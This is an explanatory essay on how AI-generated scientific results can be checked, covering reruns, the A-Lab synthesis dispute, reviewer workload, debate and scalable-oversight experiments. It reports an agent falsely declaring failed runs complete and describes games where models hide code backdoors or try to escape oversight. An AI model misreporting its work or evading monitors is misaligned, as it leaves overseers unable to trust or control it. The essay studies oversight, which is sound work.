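To rerun a data analysis, someone runs the original code on the original data, preferably on a different computer, and compares the output with the numbers in the paper. This catches invented numbers, missing files, and results left over from an earlier version of the code. Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise several attempts to reproduce published work:

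- In a 2018 study, researchers asked for the data and code behind 204 randomly chosen papers in *Science*. They could reproduce the results of only 26%.
- One researcher tried to rebuild the methods of 255 machine-learning papers from the text alone and succeeded for 63.5%.
- An AI agent tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 papers in computational physics and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of the papers.

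A failed attempt to rerun an analysis doesn't prove the result is wrong, because the data or code may be unavailable. AI-produced analyses should be easier to rerun, since the system can save everything it used. Beyond the small check of Kosmos's statements, there is little evidence on how often such reruns succeed.

AI agents can now do much of the work of reproducing published computational results. On CORE-Bench, which tests this ability, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% with a model from late 2025. Agents' own reports of success are less reliable. In a 2026 test on complete scientific workflows, three quarters of one agent program's failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. A laboratory should therefore use ordinary software to compare the agent's numbers with the published ones.

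A successful rerun shows only that the code gives the same answer. If the code uses the wrong dataset, it will produce the same wrong number every time. Someone also has to compare the code with the method in the paper, which is harder to automate. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a test in which automated verifiers with access to logs caught nearly all planted execution failures but fewer mismatches between paper and code.

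Running the code on data with a known answer can reveal faults that an ordinary rerun misses. Suppose an analysis compares treated and untreated patients. An analyst can randomly shuffle the outcomes among the patients, which removes any real effect of the treatment, then rerun the analysis, and do this 1,000 times. At the usual 5% threshold, a sound method will find an effect in about 50 of the runs. If it finds an effect in 300 of them, it is producing too many false positives. The analyst can also add an artificial effect of known size and check whether the method recovers it.

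Neither test shows whether the finding would hold up in new data. Large projects that repeated published studies reproduced 36% of the tested results in psychology and 61% in experimental economics.

### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab used a database of calculated structures to choose target compounds predicted to be stable or nearly so. Robots mixed and heated powders to make them, then measured each product's X-ray diffraction pattern, a series of peaks that depends on how the atoms in a crystal are arranged. Machine-learning models identified the likely compounds. Automated software then carried out Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern fits the measured one. A synthesis counted as a success if the target made up more than half of the product. The team originally claimed to have made 41 of 58 targets, a success rate of 71%, Chemistry World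 reports.

Palgrave, Schoop and their co-workers then examined the diffraction patterns. The team had also produced a few compounds with human help, and it classed 36 of the total as full successes. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, found at least one of these errors in 35 of the 36:

| Error | Compounds affected |
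|---|---|
| The model fitted the measured pattern too poorly to support the claim | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms had the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The identification was right, but chemists had already reported the compound | 3 |

The most common error concerns how atoms are arranged in a crystal. In an ordered crystal of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, each metal has its own positions, while in a disordered one the two metals are mixed at random over the same positions. The database contained only ordered structures, so a compound could look new even if chemists had known its disordered version for decades. Five of the A-Lab's products were probably known compounds related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

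Leeman and colleagues argue that researchers must show both that a new material could explain the measurements and that it explains them better than known materials would. In its analysis, the A-Lab mainly looked for confirmation that its new materials fit the measurements.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with additional data that he argued confirmed the syntheses. He accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

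Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published a formal correction, *Author Correction*, in 2026. They explain that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and reanalysed the other 40 by hand, and reviewers assessed the reanalysis. It confirmed 36 compounds, not the same 36 that the critics examined, and was inconclusive for the other four.

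The corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) gives a success rate of 63%, or 36 of 57 targets. The title no longer includes the word "novel", although a summary line in one online copy still refers to 41 novel compounds.

The critics were therefore right that the paper had not established novelty. Whether the A-Lab made what it set out to make depends partly on the definition of success. The corrected paper counts partially disordered versions of its targets as successes, but the critics would call many of these versions known compounds. The two groups also disagree about some of the measurements. The team reports that it could fit the patterns of its 36 successes well enough only by including the target, while Leeman and colleagues fitted several patterns with known compounds.

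More careful fitting may not settle every case. Tin and antimony, for example, scatter X-rays almost equally, so X-ray diffraction can hardly show whether they are ordered. Chemists would need another kind of measurement, and ideally purer samples.

The critics also had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs. If the A-Lab team had released its raw diffraction data with the paper, outside experts could have checked the claims more easily and accurately.

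### Claims with no quick test

A search can show that a result isn't new by finding a single earlier paper, but it can't prove that the result is new. A search tool will also miss any source outside the collections it covers.

Correct results may still have little value. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a project that used AI to screen 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Of the 200 candidate solutions the project graded, 63 were correct but only 13 were meaningful, and most of those were rediscoveries. A proof assistant could have helped confirm which solutions were correct, but it couldn't have identified the meaningful ones. The nearest thing to a test of importance is whether other researchers later use the result. That can take years, and a laboratory has to decide what to work on much sooner.

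Interpretation is difficult because several explanations may fit the same result. Researchers can sometimes find an experiment for which the explanations predict different outcomes, but they first have to think of the alternatives, which takes knowledge of the subject. The A-Lab's critics could think of them because they knew which disordered compounds chemists had already made.

Causal claims from observational data depend on how the data came about. Suppose 38 of 200 patients who took a drug died (19%), compared with 27 of 200 who did not take it (13.5%). The drug looks harmful. But the comparison reverses when we separate the patients by how ill they were:

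| | Died with the drug | Died without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 36 of 150 (24%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Mildly ill | 2 of 50 (4%) | 12 of 150 (8%) |

If doctors recorded the severity before treatment, the separate comparisons are more informative and suggest that the drug helped. If they recorded it afterwards, the drug may have affected which patients counted as severely ill, and the separate comparisons could mislead. The numbers and the code are the same either way, so a rerun can't show which comparison to believe.

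Some statistical tests can expose a bad causal argument, as the trend test did for HLER's study of health insurance. Even if the study had passed, the trends might not have stayed parallel without the insurance scheme. A randomised trial gives much stronger evidence, but it may be slow, expensive or unethical. Without one, the conclusion depends on people who know how the patients were treated and how the data were recorded.

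## Whether human checking keeps pace with the models

People still have to judge whatever the tests leave open, and they can fall behind if models produce more work than they have time to read, or work they can't judge however long they have. Hiring more reviewers helps with the first problem but much less with the second. A laboratory can find out which problem it has by giving its reviewers analyses with planted errors and as much time as they want. If they now catch most of the errors, they were short of time before, and if not, the work is too hard for them or they lack the materials to check it.

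### Weeks of output, months of review

Gusev and Bernal Neira gave their AI agents a description of a topic or a whole field, access to papers and software, and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. The agents chose their own problems. They ran on four subscriptions that cost $800 a month in total. By 25 September 2026, after a few weeks, the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers in optimisation and physical science, including 22 full drafts. They had also proposed 8 programmes of laboratory experiments.

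The researchers assumed that one person would need three working days to check each of these 53 items, or about 160 working days in total, which is more than seven months. Nobody has done this checking yet, and the researchers consider three days short for a careful check. If the agents took four weeks, eight people would have had to review full time to keep up with them. The researchers estimate that the agents spent most of their time waiting for usage limits to reset, so a larger budget would probably have put reviewers further behind.

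This estimate covers mainly theoretical work, which agents can produce without a laboratory. Some of the papers may also be too minor or too close to earlier work to deserve three days of review, but a reviewer has to read part of a paper to find that out. Other teams have the same problem. An automated system called ScientistTwo generated 86 papers, and human reviewers read only 33 of them.

### How much of the saved time goes into checking

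Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and United Kingdom. On average, the scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, gives more of the results:

- Among those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it checking AI outputs, and 46% spent more than a quarter.
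- About 44% of all the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection.
- Their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, according to 41%.

The scientists came from online panels, which may have included too many frequent AI users. People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that participants in its early 2025 study overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by an average of 40 percentage points. If a scientist spends two hours a week checking and believes that AI saves seven, checking seems to take 29% of the saved time, but it takes half if AI saves only four hours.

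Some of the saving may also come from skipping checks. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, argues for comparing the whole workflow with and without AI, up to the point where someone uses the result. If an analyst finishes early because nobody checked the output, the work may have moved to whoever later finds the mistake. Lijo also proposes calculating how many hours an undetected error must take up before the tool stops saving time overall. If AI saves two hours per analysis but lets an extra 5 in 100 analyses go out with an error, the break-even point is 2/0.05 = 40 hours per error. Withdrawing a published paper could easily take longer.

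In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), who all list an OpenAI affiliation, analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. They may have checked other answers outside the conversation, so we can't conclude that they accepted the rest unchecked.

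### A conference that recruited more reviewers

The AI conference AAAI received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the committee overseeing peer review tripled over the same period, to 28,000 people. Submissions per committee member therefore fell by about a third.

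A field can sometimes review papers as fast as they are submitted, at least for a while. AAAI's 75,000 authors gave it a large pool of potential reviewers, but one researcher with a group of AI agents adds many papers to the queue and only one possible reviewer. Rapid recruitment may also lower the quality of review. When a committee triples in a year, at least two thirds of its members did not serve on it the year before.

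### What happens when output doubles and reviewers don't

Suppose a laboratory produces 100 analyses a month, of which 10% are wrong, and its reviewers have time to check all 100. They catch 30% of the errors, as in the earlier examples, and for simplicity never reject a correct analysis. The table shows what happens as output doubles and the reviewers still check 100 analyses, chosen at random:

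| Analyses per month | Share reviewed | Wrong before review | Errors caught | Wrong analyses released | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 10 | 3 | 7 | 7.2% |
| 200 | 50% | 20 | 3 | 17 | 8.6% |
| 400 | 25% | 40 | 3 | 37 | 9.3% |
| 800 | 12.5% | 80 | 3 | 77 | 9.7% |

If models produce more analyses while total review time stays the same, reviewers catch as many errors as before but reduce the overall error rate by less. Spreading their time over every analysis might not help. Suppose one in ten analyses contains an error, and reviewers checking 100 analyses catch 30% of the errors, or three. If they instead spend half as long on each of 200 analyses and their detection rate falls to 15%, they still catch three errors, now out of 20.

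A better model could make up for this. If the model's error rate halved each time its output doubled, it would always produce 10 wrong analyses a month. The laboratory would release 7 of them at first and between 9 and 10 after three doublings. The overall error rate would be low, but almost entirely because the model had improved.

Measuring the error rate is much easier to scale than removing errors. The earlier bound of 1%, from finding no errors in 300 outputs, holds whether the batch contains 10,000 outputs or a million, so a laboratory can keep the same audit when its output doubles. But a batch of a million could still contain almost 10,000 wrong outputs.

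### When the laboratory sets the pace

Results accumulate more slowly when each one needs an experiment. Zitnik's *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution can take almost no resources, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that the gap between ideas and tests is widening in most disciplines. Automated laboratories may help, but they are expensive, suit only some fields, and can't make cells grow faster.

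One of Google DeepMind's examples shows why expert opinion is a poor substitute for experiment. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He chose two based on the literature and decades of experience, and the company's Co-Scientist system chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs showed any benefit, while two of the system's three blocked fibrosis. Five drugs are far too few to compare the expert with the system, but a reviewer who shared Peltz's views might well have rejected the two that worked.

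*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, to show how a slow step limits the whole. If a share q of the work can't go any faster and AI makes the rest k times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / [q + (1 − q)/k].

If 10% of the work can't be sped up (q = 10%), the overall speed-up can never exceed 10, however much faster the rest becomes (k). The paper applies this limit to scientific insights that must come one after another, but it applies equally to checking. If experiments and human review take up 40% of a project, making everything else instantaneous would make the project only 2.5 times as fast.

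### When experts stop improving the answers

In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well models answer questions about health. Physicians wrote the criteria for a good answer, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded each response against them. OpenAI also asked physicians to write answers, sometimes working from a model's responses. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians without AI scored lowest. Physicians could improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them, but they did not improve the scores when they worked from the answers of GPT-4.1 and o3, released in April 2025.

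The physicians' edits stopped helping after only about seven months, and models have improved a great deal since. But the result is a limited measure of review. The physicians had to produce a better answer overall, which is a different task from deciding whether an answer is safe to use. Scores also depended on completeness and communication, so a physician could correct a dangerous mistake and still lose points for a shorter answer. GPT-4.1 was both the grader and one of the models tested, although its grades agreed with physicians' about as well as physicians' grades agreed with one another.

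OpenAI still relied on physicians for a newer test based on clinicians' real conversations with AI. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), three or more physicians judged each example over three rounds of review. Experts can remain useful judges when they work together and have enough time, but few laboratories could review every output this way.

*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) describes a group of scientists who wrote a climate science report with an AI assistant. They expanded and improved the assistant's proposals and contributed most of the final text. All of them estimated that AI had made the work at least twice as fast, but none fully trusted it. The survey percentages are consistent with 13 respondents, four of whom agreed that the AI had anchored their thinking. The study shows that experts can still contribute to an open-ended task, but adding material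 is different from catching errors, and the survey didn't measure how many errors they missed.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested error-finding more directly, using long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban. Experts had marked the mistakes in advance. On some tasks, human experts did better than the best models available in early 2025. The comparison needs repeating with current models, which are much stronger.

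Even before AI wrote any proofs, experts sometimes could not check them reliably. Gusev and Bernal Neira recall that referees worked for years on the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and could not certify it. Researchers completed a computer-checked version in 2014. Gusev and Bernal Neira also mention a widely used 2010 result in quantum information theory whose proof had a gap that no one found for thirteen years.

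### What an expert audit measures when the model is better

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with a 5% error rate, and the experts who audit it are wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, they will disagree with it on

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 14%

of the questions. The experts are wrong in about two thirds of these cases. Anyone who treated their answers as gold labels would put the model's error rate at 14%, almost three times too high. If the model improved until it was wrong only 1% of the time, the figure would fall only to 10.8%.

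If the experts and the model tend to make the same mistakes, the audit could instead make the model look too good. Either way, the result reflects the experts' ability more than the model's. A larger sample won't help, as with any faulty gold labels. The laboratory needs better labels, which might come from a mechanical test, an experiment, or a method that helps experts judge work they couldn't judge alone.

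### Debate

Researchers in scalable oversight have proposed several such methods. In one of the simplest, a model writes a critique of an output to help the human judge. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models criticise each other:

1. A question has two possible answers, and each model argues for one of them.
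2. Each model presents its evidence and attacks the other's argument, often over several rounds.
3. A judge who knows less than the models reads the exchange and chooses an answer.
4. If developers use the debate for training, they reward the model that won.

Debate between models relies on false claims being harder to defend than to refute. Suppose one model argues that a drug reduced deaths, based on a comparison of equally ill patients. The other replies that doctors recorded how ill the patients were only after treatment, and cites the row in the data that shows this. The judge can check that row without repeating the whole analysis.

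Recchia and colleagues cite two experiments, from 2023 and 2024, in which debate helped human judges choose the right answer. In the first, people judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In the second, the researchers had trained the debaters only to be persuasive, without telling them which answers were correct. In a third study, with language models as judges, debate also usually worked better than a single adviser in mathematics, programming and logic.

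Much of the evidence on debate with human judges comes from questions about stories that the debaters could read in full and the judges couldn't. A debater could therefore win by quoting a passage. A reviewer of a new scientific result may already have all the data but not know how to interpret it, and it's unclear how much debate would help in that case. When people in the experiment with GPT-3.5 read arguments for both answers, they were still no more accurate than the model alone.

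Debate may also work less well on harder questions. A model may recognise the right answer from patterns it can't put into words, while the wrong answer has a simple argument in its favour. Training models to win debates could then teach them to prefer the answer that is easier to defend. A dishonest debater could also give an argument with hundreds of steps, one of them false. If the honest debater couldn't find the false step, it could only tell the judge that the argument must contain a mistake.

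A laboratory that tries debate should therefore measure more than how often judges choose the right answer. Recchia and colleagues recommend test questions with known errors, so that researchers can see whether the debaters point out the real flaw or win with a bad argument.

### Splitting the judgement among specialists

An AI-written result may combine several fields, so no one person can judge all of it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* proposes asking specialists only what they can rule out. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient has no heart disease without knowing what the patient does have.

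These partial judgements are enough to estimate a model's accuracy. Suppose each case has K possible diagnoses, exactly one of which is right, and each belongs to a different specialist:

1. The model chooses a diagnosis for every case.
2. The laboratory picks one of the K specialists at random for each case, without looking at the model's choice.
3. The specialist says whether the patient has the condition in their field.
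4. Among the cases where the answer is no, the laboratory counts how often the model chose the diagnosis that the specialist ruled out.

If the model is right, the specialist can't have ruled out its answer. If it is wrong, the chance that the specialist happened to rule out that particular wrong answer is 1/(K − 1). If m is the share of cases in which the model's choice matches the diagnosis ruled out, then

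accuracy = 1 − (K − 1)m.

With five possible diagnoses and 60 matches in 1,000 cases, the estimate is 1 − 4 × 0.06 = 76%, and nobody had to identify the right diagnosis in any of the cases.

To match the precision of ordinary gold labels, this approach needs (K − 2 + A)/A times as many judgements, where A is the true accuracy. That is about five times as many in this example, and about 25 times as many with 20 possible diagnoses. If specialists wrongly rule out enough correct answers to add one percentage point to m, the estimated accuracy falls by four points.

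The paper also combines these judgements with a small number of ordinary labels, and reports that developers can use them to improve an AI system as well as evaluate it. But the calculation above gives only the average accuracy, so it leaves most wrong answers unidentified. It also requires a complete list of possible answers, which a new scientific question usually doesn't have.

A laboratory could divide the review of a research paper in the same way. A statistician, a chemist and a programmer would each try to refute the part they understand, and any one of them could stop the paper. A paper that passes all three may still contain an error in how the parts fit together. The Kosmos reports were least accurate where they combined data analysis and literature into an interpretation, and this kind of review would be least likely to catch errors there.

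### How oversight success falls as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much weaker an overseer can be than the model it oversees. They set up games in which one language model tries to get past another, and gave each model separate Elo ratings for the two roles. If G is the overseer's rating and H is its opponent's, then

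chance that the overseer wins = 1 / [1 + 10^((H − G)/400)].

An overseer rated 200 points above its opponent wins 76% of the time. It wins 50% of the time when their ratings are equal and 9% when it is rated 400 points lower.

The researchers compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena ratings. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line and levels off. How quickly oversight fails depends on whether the overseer or the model being overseen gains more from general ability. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no more likely to win. In a game about finding hidden faults in computer code, the models hiding the faults gained more than the models looking for them.

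A weak overseer can also work in stages, by overseeing a slightly stronger model that then oversees a stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so four stages that each succeed 90% of the time give only a 66% chance overall. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of stages for each game. These are the resulting chances of success when the final model is 400 points ahead in general ability, a gap at which people would prefer its answers about 91% of the time:

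| Game | What the overseer must do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an opponent | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed in debate would be right 50% of the time, which partly explains why debate looks much better than the others. Success falls further as the gap grows, though debate can't fall much below 50%.

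These figures do not forecast how human review will perform, because language models played every role, including the judge, and the dishonest ones were instructed to deceive. Most errors in AI-written science probably don't come from a model trying to evade its reviewer. The calculation also extends straight lines fitted to simple games and assumes the stages are independent. In the code game, more capable models won more often because they more often produced a working hidden fault. Once they had one, they were no more likely than less capable models to get it past the overseer, so the 10.0% partly reflects programming skill.

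A laboratory choosing a review method should prefer tasks in which the checker has an advantage that doesn't shrink as the model improves. Proof assistants are the clearest example, since they can check a proof that no person could have found. Automatic logs help similarly. If a system does 20 runs and reports only one, a reviewer who can see all 20 doesn't have to be cleverer than the system to notice.

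### Should a person judge every result?

Journals come closest to requiring human checking, since their rules make human authors responsible for carefully reviewing whatever an AI wrote. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that Codreanu expects people to remain necessary for validation in the short and medium term, partly because expert judgement and repeated experiments are central to science.

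Requiring people to judge every result is realistic where experiments limit the number of results. If an experiment takes three months, a three-day review adds about 5% to the time. The requirement is also worthwhile where a mistake could injure a patient. For theoretical work, it would either hold back most of the output or encourage people to approve papers they haven't read. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that when people did the research themselves, they couldn't put their names to much more than they understood, but now they can.

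Requiring human review of every paper also doesn't help if the papers are too difficult for reviewers to judge. If they can't tell correct results from incorrect ones, reading every paper adds to their work without lowering the error rate.

### Judging only what a field builds on

A field could instead let unread results circulate, clearly labelled, and require a person to understand a result before others rely on it. Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest that each field decide which kinds of results need this check. If other work came to depend on only 5 of their 53 items, fully reviewing those 5 would take 15 days, instead of 160 days for all 53.

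It is hard to tell when people have started to build on a result. AI agents can produce a chain of ten results in a day, each depending on the one before, and a mistake in the first may invalidate them all. A laboratory could record these dependencies automatically and require a review of any result once, say, three others rely on it. Even then, wide use doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a mistake, as the 13-year gap in quantum information theory shows.

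Some results also need review before anyone uses them, because they are dangerous if correct. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a drug-discovery model that researchers redirected to look for toxic molecules. In under six hours it proposed tens of thousands, including known nerve agents. Waiting to see whether others build on such a result would be a serious mistake.

### Leaving most of the checking to AI and machines

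The third position is that AI reviewers and mechanical tests should do most of the checking, and people should be responsible for the process. Thang Luong, who leads a mathematics project at Google DeepMind, warns of "proof indigestion" as AI produces results faster than people can review them. He argues that automated verification must become standard.

Gusev and Bernal Neira add the condition that experts should check a random sample of what the AI reviewers accept, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit whenever the models change. A field would hand over a type of result to AI reviewers only if audits showed that they judged it at least as well as people do, and would take it back if a later audit showed otherwise. In Gusev and Bernal Neira's own project, agents found and corrected every error they know of before a person looked at the work. This is encouraging, but they did no separate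 human review of the same material, so nobody knows how many errors the agents missed.

AI review can also fail as a filter. Verma asked six OpenAI models to review 137 papers submitted to a language-technology conference in 2017. Four of the models accepted nearly all of the papers and the other two accepted about two thirds, whereas the conference had accepted less than a quarter. The models had only the conference's instructions, without a target acceptance rate, so clearer thresholds might have helped.

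Kelkar (2026), in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI*, worries that easily produced AI checks will create more disputes than answers. In October 2026 an anonymous author published an AI audit of work by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman. Two agents repeated the analyses and a third checked the results. The author reported several problems but released no data or code, so other researchers couldn't check the audit. Kelkar thinks AI review could work well when authors and reviewers cooperate, but expects an endless series of papers and counter-papers when they don't. Requiring every AI review to include its code and evidence would prevent the most obvious abuses, but somebody would still have to settle the disagreements.

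Making a person accountable for AI-produced science adds little if that person can only sign off on it. The person needs the authority to stop a release, enough expertise to choose what to audit, and enough time to do the audit. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue for training more people who understand each field, although they admit they can't yet say exactly what those people will do.

For the volume problem, this third position fits the evidence best, provided the audit is large enough. Suppose a laboratory has the 53 items and 39 days of expert time. It runs every available mechanical test, spends 15 days reviewing the 5 items that other work depends on, and uses the remaining 24 days to review 8 randomly chosen items from the other 48. If the experts would notice any serious error and find none in those 8, up to 13 of the 48 could still contain one, at 95% confidence. The laboratory could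 publish the 48 as unreviewed drafts with that figure, but it would be hard to justify presenting them as checked.

When work is too hard for experts to judge, even a large audit may not give a meaningful error rate. A proof assistant can still help check a theorem, and an experiment can help test a prediction. If no available experiment can test a causal interpretation, the laboratory should label it as untested, however many human or AI reviewers agree with it.
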